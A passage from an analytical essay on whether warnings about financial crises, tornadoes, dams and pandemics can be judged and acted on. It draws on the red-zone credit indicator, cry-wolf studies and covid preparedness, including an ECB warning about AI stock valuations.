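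Bezemer argues that lucky guessers would have little theory in common, so a shared approach is a sign of insight. However, the twelve didn't share much. Only three of them, Godley, Keen and Michael Hudson, had explicit accounting models. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices, and Shiller mostly on the psychology of booms. Besides, people who share a gloomy theory will all be right when a crash finally comes, however long they have been wrong. Nikiforos, in *Not All Macro Models Failed to Predict the Crisis*, quotes a similar objection from the economist Noah Smith, that anyone who predicts a crash every year or two can eventually claim success. Nikiforos defends Godley's record, though he does so on the website of the institute where Godley worked.

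To judge whether sound warnings could be picked out before the crisis, someone would have to count the people who used accounting models and were wrong, and the earlier false alarms of the twelve forecasters. Bezemer counts neither. He mentions several of the forecasters' earlier successes, such as Harrison's 1983 forecast of the recessions of 1992, but these don't show how often they were wrong. He also concedes that an accounting model can show that growth is unsustainable without showing when it will end. The models therefore can't explain why some of the twelve got the date right.

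### The crisis that leading economists expected

An official who consulted eminent economists in 2005 would have found them agreeing about the danger of a fall in the dollar, not about the crisis that came in 2008. The historian Adam Tooze describes their concern in *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The United States had large trade and budget deficits, and Asian governments had built up trillions of dollars in claims on it. If they suddenly sold those claims, the dollar would fall and American interest rates would jump. Paul Krugman, among others, warned that this would be painful. Summers, who had dismissed Rajan's paper, called the relationship with China a "balance of financial terror".

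China didn't sell its dollar assets. When the crisis came, investors everywhere wanted the safety of American government debt, and the dollar rose. The damage came from a run on banks in America and Europe, which had been lending to each other on a huge scale.

The economists who expected a dollar crisis did well on most of Goldman's tests. They were distinguished, they broadly agreed, and their critics had no obvious answer. They had also reasoned from accounts, which weakens Bezemer's case a little. Trade deficits and foreign lending have to match, but only as net figures. A European bank that borrows $100 billion in New York and lends $100 billion there has a net position of zero, and may still collapse if its lenders want their money back before its borrowers can pay. Tooze's point is that the net figures were correct and said almost nothing about what would cause a crisis. (Godley's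 models did track debts as well as trade, so this is only a partial counterexample.)

The dollar warning may not have been a false alarm, though there is no way to test this. Tooze notes that it may have led American officials to manage the danger. Hank Paulson, the Treasury secretary during the crisis, worked hard to reassure Beijing. If that is why China held on to its dollars, the warning was sound, and the economists' mistake was to pay too little attention to the banks.

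The political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell argue that the warning signs of the British crisis were much less clear at the time than they seem now. In its reports before 2007, the Bank of England named several of the weaknesses that later mattered, including banks' growing dependence on short-term borrowing in financial markets. But it also described the system as highly resilient, so anyone who wanted to ignore the warnings could quote that assessment instead.

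### The red zone

If officials can't reliably choose between experts, they may do better with a numerical indicator that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, tested one on 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or when lenders and depositors withdrew money in a panic. In an average year, a country had a 4% chance of entering a crisis.

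A country is in the red zone if debt and asset prices have both risen unusually fast over the past three years. For businesses, this means growth in debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of the sample and growth in share prices is in the top third. For households, the same cutoffs apply to household debt and house prices. A country in the red zone had roughly a 40% chance of a crisis within three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. A 40% chance would fail the "more likely than not" test that the US Supreme Court applied to benzene, but few people would ignore it for a banking crisis.

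Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser "yellow zone", which requires only that debt growth be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. Each alarm is one country in one year, so a boom that lasts several years counts several times.

| Alarm | Number of alarms | Share followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that had an alarm in the three years before |
|---|---|---|---|
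| Red zone for businesses and households together | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Red zone for businesses | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Red zone for households | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Red zone for either | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Yellow zone for either | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

An official who acts only when both sectors are in the red zone will raise few false alarms but miss most crises. Acting on every yellow zone would catch most crises, but four out of five alarms would be false. The US household sector was in the red zone from 2002 to 2006, so anyone who called for action in 2002 would have had time to prepare but would have seemed wrong for several years.

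The researchers knew about 2008, so they checked whether their results depended on choosing a measure that would have predicted it. The results are similar if they leave out the 2008 crisis, or if they set the limits for each year using only earlier data. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had already shown in 2002 that fast growth in credit and asset prices together tended to come before banking crises. Bezemer left Borio off his list of successful forecasters because one of Borio's papers, from 2004, gave no date, even though Borio had helped find a usable signal.

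The percentages are based on less evidence than the number of alarms suggests. Booms spread across borders, and in 2007 about a third of the countries in the sample were in a red zone, so many of the correct alarms belong to a single worldwide crisis. Germany wasn't near the red zone that year and had a crisis anyway. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of other countries in the red zone, their estimate for Germany rose to 37%.

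"Predictable Financial Crises" calculates when officials should act by assuming that a crisis costs 150% of a year's GDP, because output usually never returns to its old path. It considers a forceful measure, such as making banks hold much more capital, that would make a coming crisis 30% less severe but cost 1% of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming. It concludes that officials should act once the chance of a crisis within three years passes 31%, as it does in the red zone. On the same figures, the simple threshold rule gives about 4%, because a cost of 2% of GDP would prevent a loss of 45%. The results differ because the 31% is the average crisis rate among all the alarms at the best setting, while the 4% is the chance of a crisis at which the expected benefit of acting on one more alarm equals the expected cost.

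Never acting would be justified only on the extreme assumption that the measures make a crisis no more than about 2% less severe. This calculation depends on guesses about how well such measures work, and Greenwood and colleagues say that good estimates don't exist. They also found that economies grew at about their usual rate after false alarms, and took this as a hint that false alarms do little harm. That seems too optimistic, because the finding doesn't show how economies would have grown if governments had restricted lending each time.

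### A capital buffer tied to credit

Basel III, the international bank rules agreed in 2010, gave regulators a tool for acting on this kind of signal, called the "countercyclical" capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. National authorities can make banks hold more capital when credit grows unusually fast, then let them use the extra when trouble comes.

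The standard guide compares a country's private debt, as a percentage of GDP, with its long-run trend. If the debt is g percentage points above the trend, and g is between 2 and 10, the suggested buffer is

2.5% × (g − 2)/8

of a bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. Below 2 points there is no buffer, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25%. Banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect at once.

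The buffer is close to what people who favour starting small want, because it grows with the signal and is easy to reverse. But the guide isn't binding, and many authorities have been slow to use it. When covid arrived in 2020, the United States had never raised its buffer above zero, and much of the euro area had little or nothing to release. Britain had a buffer of 1% and was planning to double it. The Bank of England cut it to zero that March so that banks could keep lending.

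No measure of credit could have predicted a pandemic, but the extra capital was useful anyway. Partly for this reason, Britain and several other countries now aim to keep a buffer even in ordinary times, so they depend less on spotting a boom early. This also helps with a weakness in the guide, which is that the trend climbs during a long boom, so debt can stay below it for years after a crash even if lending is growing fast again. The buffer has not yet faced a credit boom and crash like that of the 2000s, and it is hard to say how much difference it would make.

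### The European Central Bank's warning about AI

In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) issued a warning about AI companies, and it is too early to tell whether the warning was sound. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the companies' market value depends on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The companies are taking on more debt, and some of them finance one another's purchases, which makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is for what they sell. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) highlighted the comparison with the internet shares that crashed in 2000.

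The ECB named some possible triggers for a fall in AI assets. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) mentions worries about financing and competition from cheaper AI models. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the bank's concern about "extreme market concentration" in American technology companies. Debt matters because it can spread losses beyond shareholders. The ECB thinks euro-area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks.

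The measures so far mostly protect banks. EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026) reports that the ECB wants to keep the existing capital buffers and limits on borrowers, with room to adjust them. The ECB sees greater weaknesses in non-banks, where protection against system-wide risks is less developed, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). In a speech covered by Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said that Europe would need new rules as it relied more on non-bank finance. In 2005, Rajan had suggested extending supervision beyond banks.

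The red zone measures whether debt and share prices are rising together, so officials could check the warning against it. But it counts all business debt relative to GDP, and a few AI companies could borrow enormous sums without moving that total much. A European official would also need the American figures, since Germany's experience in 2008 shows that a crisis can spread from abroad.

In the review's foreword, Vujčić gives no date or probability and says only that banks "could" face spillovers. Bezemer would have left him off the list for the same reason he left off Rajan. Such a warning is nearly impossible to prove wrong, so it helps to decide now what would count as right or wrong. Suppose AI shares fall by a third before the end of 2029. The ECB will have been right if the losses then force funds or banks to cut lending to other businesses. If lending carries on, as it did between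 2001 and 2003, the ECB will have been right about the prices but wrong about the danger to the financial system.

If no such fall happens by then, that should count against the warning, only slightly if the ECB put the chance at one in five but heavily if it put it at four in five. The ECB publishes its review twice a year, so if it gave a probability and a date for each main risk, outsiders could start to check its record within a few years.

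## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

The five views also differ on how much a false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning. If people stop listening after a few false alarms, an institution that acts early loses trust it will need later, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. Otherwise, a false alarm wastes only the precaution itself. Grace's argument for putting up with 99 false alarms to stop one wolf attack depends on people continuing to listen.

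The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to warnings because of earlier false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, studied it in the laboratory for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how he threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm made people trust the warnings less. But people can lose some trust in a siren and still take shelter when they hear it, so later researchers have studied how people act when they are warned.

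### Tornado warnings in the United States

Much of this research is about American tornadoes, because forecasters issue many tornado warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical gap between one area and the average, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The analysis accounted for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. But Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualty numbers that people had ignored warnings, and did not observe anyone's response.

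For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within a few weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with a higher false-alarm rate were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that a rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by almost 40%.

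Yet most of the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% chose 1 or 2, although in most of their areas more than half of the warnings had been false. After allowing for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that the real rate didn't predict what residents believed about it, and their beliefs didn't predict what they did. The researchers urge caution about the link between real rates and behaviour. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part. Everyone in a county had the same official rate, so the study in effect compared 17 places, which may have differed in other ways.

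A larger survey found no link between the actual rate of false alarms in a county and whether residents said they had acted on a warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and compared their answers with their home counties' warning records. On average, respondents thought 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual figure was about 87%. Around three in ten lived in counties where every tornado warning in the past five years had been false.

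People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps both groups paid more attention to warnings. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess those warnings. Respondents reported relief and gratitude after false alarms, but no more anger than during a warning.

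### Why the tornado studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because real and perceived false-alarm rates are different things. People don't keep count of warnings, but someone who has sheltered in a bathroom five times for nothing may be slower to do it again, and a survey of opinions could miss this. The perceived rate is also hard to interpret. People who trust their local forecasters tend to think false alarms are rarer, and someone who already ignores warnings may call them unreliable as an excuse. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan and again found no significant relationship between real and perceived rates. But people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found for tornadoes.

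Casualties also depend on how quickly people take shelter, which a survey can easily miss. By 2004, warnings came an average of about 13 minutes before a tornado. Someone who waited for ten of those minutes could still truthfully report taking shelter, and people who waited too long and died can't answer a survey. Simmons and Sutter's results could therefore reflect delays among a small number of people, even if most people responded as usual.

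Official statistics also count very different events as false alarms. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning is officially false, but a family who watched it pass has good reason to shelter next time. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, in some cases a lie. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a fault.

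Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, lies below a 200-foot dam, and a breach could send a 30-foot wave towards it. In July 2020, workers accidentally set off the warning system, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Cars jammed the roads, and one resident, Collienne Becker, gave up trying to leave and went home expecting to die. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". Becker said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal if the dam failed, but it does not seem unreasonable after so many false alarms.

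Explaining a false alarm may help keep people responding. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, says that people are usually no less likely to respond to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. A tornado's near miss is easier to explain than a broken siren, because the forecaster can show people where the tornado went.

### Experiments with forecasts and advice

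Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used a computer game in which 388 students decided whether to salt roads to prevent ice on each of 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. By the threshold rule, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the method most fully.

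Most students had a computer adviser, which recommended salting when that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. At the 10% setting, 38 of its 56 recommendations were false alarms, and students rated their trust in the forecasts at 2.3 out of 6. At the 40% setting, 8 of 15 were false alarms, and the trust rating was 2.8. Students followed the advice more closely at 20% or 30% than at 10%, evidence of a cry-wolf effect. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. Some of the distrust was deserved, because an adviser that recommends salting at a 10% chance wastes money.

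Students also followed the advice less closely at the 40% setting, perhaps because the adviser had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the US National Weather Service and less willingness to respond in future. In a British experiment described below, however, missed events made people spend more on protection. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

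Stating the probability worked better than making the adviser more cautious. Raising the adviser's setting from 20% to 30% did not significantly change students' trust, how closely they followed the advice or how well they decided. But keeping the setting at 20% and also showing students the chance of freezing cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect decisions would have cost $920.

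*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) used another cost-loss game to compare bare advice with bare probabilities. In one version, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Paying was worthwhile only when the chance of loss was above 75%, and the chance averaged 50%, so paying was usually a mistake. When paying was worthwhile, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, while students who saw only the advice to pay did so 62% of the time. False alarms made both groups less willing to respond, especially the group that saw only advice. Explaining how the computer had worked out its advice was not an adequate substitute for giving the probability.

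Stating the probability of an unlikely hazard can discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the road game, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was worth the cost. They evidently thought a chance of about one in five was too low to act on. LeClerc suggests also telling people how much more likely than usual the event is. For example, by one estimate a smoker's risk of lung cancer is 1.25%, which is almost six times a non-smoker's. Such comparisons get people's attention, but they can also make people too cautious.

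More recent experiments have also found a cry-wolf effect, but not in every setting. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports on an online game in which members of the British public could pay for protection against extreme weather over ten seasons. For nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, another saw forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third saw forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. People with a history of false alarms spent less on protection when warned. But they still spent more when the stated probability was higher, and the effect of past false alarms was small by comparison.

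*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which drivers received in-car warnings that an ambulance or police car was approaching. A single false alarm made no significant difference at the second warning. At the third, drivers who had received at least one false warning took about 18 seconds to move over after the vehicle came into view, compared with about 14 seconds for those who had received only true warnings. People can also ignore warnings for other reasons. In an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds even when they were fairly reliable.

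### A 5% chance of wolf

In a modern version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and decide he is an alarmist. By the third night they no longer come, and a wolf eats them all.

The villagers' mistake was to treat the first quiet night as proof that the boy was wrong. If his figure is correct, a quiet night will follow 95% of his warnings. If a villager initially thinks it equally likely that the boy is right and that there are no wolves at all, then after one quiet night the villager should still put the chance that the boy is right at 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

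Enough quiet nights would be strong evidence against the boy's figure, though. If the nights are independent and the chance really is 5%, the probability of n quiet nights in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at the 59th night. A record can also show that a warner understates the danger. After a hundred warnings of a 5% chance, about five wolves should have come, and twelve or more would be very surprising. The villagers should also check the nights when he gives a different figure, because a boy who says 5% every night may be right on average and still not help them decide when to get up.

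Some participants in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment had this kind of evidence against their forecasts. In the false-alarm group, the stated probabilities implied that about 30% of warnings would be false, but the researchers had designed the forecasts so that about 57% would be. Because these forecasts exaggerated the danger, it was sensible to spend less after a warning.

The same test is almost useless for a single rare hazard. If the dam's director puts the chance of failure at 0.3% a year, the dam would have to stand for almost 1,000 years before its survival became as surprising as 59 quiet nights. A decade without a failure is therefore hardly any evidence against the warning. The director can learn more by checking forecasts for many dams, or the engineer's predictions of gauge readings.

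### Rare hazards and institutions

Most of these studies involve students or members of the public who receive frequent warnings of hazards that soon pass. A health ministry may receive only a few serious pandemic warnings in a generation, so its staff have less chance to get into the habit of ignoring them and more time to find out why the last one was false. But false alarms can affect experts too. According to Nautilus, repeated false alarms in intensive care can make nurses less responsive, even though they know what a missed alarm could mean.

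A single false alarm can affect people in opposite ways. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent out an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time.

Officials also have to consider how people will judge them. Ardid and colleagues contrast the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, with the failures to warn people at Ontake and Whakaari. No major eruption followed the evacuation, but later reviewers thought it was justified. The failures to warn drew lasting criticism. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt that a false alarm always ruins an institution's reputation.

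People can also stop listening to an institution because of alarms that others issued. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to mobile phones in the alert system's first decade, on subjects from missing children to storms. Someone who turns the alerts off after too many about missing children may miss one about a tornado. Laboratory experiments with a single forecaster can't measure this effect.

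The director can include the cry-wolf effect as an extra cost of acting. Suppose that after one needless lowering of the reservoir, the farmers would resist the next order, and the delay would reduce the share of flood damage prevented from 75% to 70%. With a 0.4% chance of a flood and a possible loss of $1 billion, the delay would cost an expected $200,000, which is small compared with the $3 million harvest. If the farmers resisted through ten such warnings, the expected cost would be $2 million, and the threshold for acting now would rise from 0.4% to almost 0.7%.

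How long distrust lasts matters as much as how strong it is at first. In one of LeClerc's experiments, students who were given poor forecasts at the start didn't regain their trust when the forecasts improved. But the game had only 120 rounds, so it is weak evidence about farmers who may not receive another order for twenty years.

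## Whether pandemic preparation lasted until it was needed

An institution can accept a warning, prepare for the hazard and still not be ready when it comes. If the dam's director buys pumps and trains a night crew this year, somebody has to keep paying for both until the flood. That may be fifteen years away, when the director may be someone who has never heard of the engineer. This matters most to people who favour starting small, because their first step is of little use if the institution can't take the next one. Pandemics are a good test of whether preparation lasts, since hardly any government disputed the general warning.

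### From bird flu to the pandemic of 2009

Two outbreaks persuaded governments to prepare. SARS, a lung disease, killed 774 people in 2003 and cost the world about $40 billion. According to one account in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence (2023), people without symptoms spread it little or not at all, so isolating the sick was enough to stop it. The next year, bird flu struck Vietnam. Only about a hundred people caught it, but about 60% of them died.

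In 2005, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks. That November, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to stockpile drugs and vaccines and to find faster ways of making vaccines. Congress approved a little over half in December.

The first pandemic to test these plans was mild for most people. A new flu virus appeared in North America in the spring of 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic that June. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated about 6 million people. In 2010, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The same year, the British Medical Journal revealed that drug companies had paid some of WHO's advisers.

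WHO asked an outside committee to review its response. The committee's chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had helped write the study of the 1976 swine flu programme. The committee criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret, but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

The 2009 warning wasn't a false alarm. Later estimates, which include people who were never tested, put first-year deaths at between about 150,000 and 575,000, most of them under 65. Critics had a better case against the plans than against the warning. WHO's alert levels measured how far a virus had spread, not how severe it was, so governments that had tied vaccine contracts to the highest level had to buy vaccine as if the pandemic were catastrophic.

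### What happened to the stockpiles

Several governments let their supplies run down after 2009. France had about 1.7 billion masks that year, but by March 2020 it had only 117 million surgical masks and none of the tighter-fitting masks that hospitals need. The US government handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, as the tighter-fitting masks are called there, from its federal stockpile in 2009 and replaced few of them. At the start of 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion.

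Cutting pandemic preparations sometimes saved little money, as in California. In 2006, the state bought three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirators. In 2011, facing a large deficit, it stopped paying for their upkeep, which cost less than $6 million a year. Officials could accept the warning about pandemics and still make this cut, because it reduced spending that year and would do harm only if a pandemic came.

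Planning units were just as easy to lose. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the White House set up an office for global health security in 2016. In 2018, the national security adviser merged it into other teams. Officials who defended the merger said the expertise remained and the old structure had been too big. It is hard to show what a separate office would have done differently in 2020.

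Britain still had plans and supplies, but mainly for flu. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, says in its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, that flawed planning had left the country with a test and trace system too small for a pandemic. Ministers relied on "misleading assurances" that the country was ready.

There was no shortage of advice. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) counts 16 reports on preparedness by eleven high-level panels and commissions since 2011, and finds that governments carried out few of their suggestions. (WHO's members had asked for the panel, which two former heads of government led.)

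Vaccine research was an exception. In 2017, governments and charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for early work on vaccines against likely epidemics. According to *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, the coalition was already seeking and funding vaccine candidates on 20 January 2020, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide. This preparation may have lasted partly because scientists used it constantly, on Ebola and other diseases, whereas stockpiled masks go unused until an emergency.

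### The ranking of 2019

In October 2019, two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

By June 2020, both were among the countries with the worst outbreaks. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* notes that Vietnam, New Zealand and Singapore had done much better than their rankings implied, and that Jamaica and Fiji, ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus. The index left out Taiwan. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found slightly more deaths in countries that scored higher, the opposite of what the scores should predict.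 The correlation was only 0.31, so the scores account for about a tenth of the variation.

The result depends heavily on when the comparison is made. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that among the larger European Union countries and Britain, those with higher scores had more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). There was no relationship by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores were associated with fewer deaths (−0.55). Early deaths probably depended a lot on where infected travellers happened to arrive, and later ones more on hospitals and vaccines. Comparing reported deaths also favours countries with young populations or little testing.

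The index may therefore have measured real strengths, such as laboratories and hospital capacity, but it didn't show whether a government would use them quickly. The United States came first overall despite scoring zero for public confidence in government. A minister who took the ranking as proof of readiness would have been badly misled in the first months, when speed mattered most.

### January to March 2020

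The Independent Panel reconstructed the first months from published studies, interviews and WHO's internal papers. Its chronology and several studies of Taiwan's response give roughly this sequence:

| Dates | What emerged | Taiwan | WHO and other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Dec–5 Jan | Wuhan reports 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, then 44 | Checks passengers from Wuhan; tests those with symptoms for 26 viruses | WHO asks China for details and alerts all governments |
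| 6–12 Jan | Scientists isolate a new coronavirus and publish its genome | Has a task force in place; develops test kits | WHO drafts guidance and recommends no travel restrictions |
| 13–19 Jan | Thailand and Japan report cases | Puts the disease in its most serious legal category | WHO reports limited spread between people |
| 20–26 Jan | China confirms spread between people and locks down Wuhan | Opens a command centre; bans mask exports | WHO's emergency committee splits on whether to declare an emergency |
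| 27 Jan–2 Feb | 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | Lets doctors see patients' recent travel | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 3–9 Feb | Over 20,000 cases in China | Rations masks; bars foreigners coming from mainland China | WHO warns of long delays in mask supplies |
| 10–23 Feb | Hundreds of infections on a cruise ship; an outbreak in northern Italy | Looks for cases it may have missed | Italy seals off eleven towns; most governments wait |
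| 24 Feb–8 Mar | Evidence that Wuhan's lockdown worked | Reopens schools after a longer winter holiday | Many countries still test mainly travellers |
| 9–23 Mar | 118,000 cases in 114 countries by 11 March | Bars most foreigners | WHO speaks of a pandemic; Italy and then Britain lock down |

People inside governments noticed the danger early. On 3 January, Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, forwarded a bulletin about the Wuhan cases to Peter Horby, who chaired the government's advisory group on new viruses, and asked him to pass on any "whispers" from Chinese colleagues. The email appears in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. In the United States, Carter Mecher, a government doctor who had helped write the bird flu plans, told colleagues on 28 January that the projected size of the outbreak already seemed hard to believe.

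The next day, Peter Navarro, President Donald Trump's trade adviser, warned in a memo that half a million Americans could die. He compared the cost of a ban on travel from China, in billions of dollars, with that of a pandemic, in trillions. This was a fair use of the threshold rule, but Navarro had no medical training and was well known for his hostility to China, which gave anyone who judged the warning by its source two reasons to ignore it. Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the CDC, had the right training and no such reputation. On 25 February, she told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that daily life might be severely disrupted. Share prices fell, and the president was reportedly furious.

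By then the warning was easy to see. WHO had declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alert, on 30 January, and anybody could follow the case counts. The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month". It says that most governments didn't understand the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the severity was uncertain. Past experience also encouraged them to wait, because WHO had declared five earlier emergencies of this kind since 2009 and none had become a disaster for the rich countries that now hesitated.

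Most governments also tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they were likely to miss the virus if it was spreading at home. Almost every case they found came from Wuhan, which looked like evidence that it wasn't.

### What Taiwan knew

Taiwan had little information that others lacked. On 31 December 2019, Lo Yi-chun, an official at Taiwan's disease control agency, read an online post about the Wuhan cases and forwarded it to colleagues. The agency then emailed WHO. Taiwan and WHO later disagreed about whether the email warned of spread between people. In the email, which The Hindu printed, the agency asked for information about seven cases of "atypical pneumonia" and mentioned that doctors had isolated the patients, but it didn't mention spread between people. Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) replies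 that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS. Taiwan's foreign ministry added that doctors isolate patients only if a disease is contagious.

WHO already knew about the outbreak from a news report and a public notice in Wuhan, so it learned little from the email. For almost three weeks it kept saying that spread between people was possible but that nobody had definitive evidence of it, while Taiwan treated the same hints as a reason to act.

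Taiwan's experience of SARS explains much of its early response. Its airports had screened arriving passengers for fever since that epidemic, and *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* describes officials updating the hospital and border procedures they had drawn up in 2003. Taiwan isn't a member of WHO, so it couldn't rely on being told about outbreaks, and its government had little faith in reassurance from Beijing. If the Wuhan outbreak had come to nothing, Taiwan's first step would have inconvenienced only the passengers on a few flights.

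Taiwan's measures became stricter as the news got worse, and it took more than 100 of them in the first 50 days, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. *The Use of Digital Tools to Mitigate the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that by 6 September 2020 Taiwan had reported seven deaths and had never imposed a national lockdown. Taiwan had large outbreaks with thousands of deaths in 2022, after vaccines had become available. Being an island helped, but Vietnam and Thailand also contained the virus early on, despite their long land borders. The Independent Panel found that countries with recent experience of SARS, Ebola or a similar disease often adapted what they had learned from it. This is only partly encouraging, because countries can forget an epidemic as easily as they can let a stockpile run down.

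### Masks and airborne spread

In late March 2020, WHO told the public that covid was "not airborne". It thought the virus travelled mainly in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and not in finer particles that hang in the air. Distance and handwashing work against droplets, but people need open windows and better masks for finer particles.

The evidence on airborne spread was already mixed. Of 61 people at a choir practice in Washington state on 10 March, 53 fell ill, including the singer who had probably brought the virus. So many infections are hard to explain by droplets alone, though the singers had also shared snacks and stacked chairs. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter that used such outbreaks and the physics of small particles to argue for airborne spread. WHO replied that the evidence was emerging but not definitive, and it didn't state plainly until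 2021 that the virus could spread through the air in crowded indoor spaces.

WHO's advisers assumed that droplets were the normal route and wanted direct proof of any other. The scientists who signed the letter thought that strong suspicion was enough to justify precautions against airborne spread, because the precautions were cheap. Nobody had proved that droplets were the main route either, but the advisers held that theory to a lower standard because it was older.

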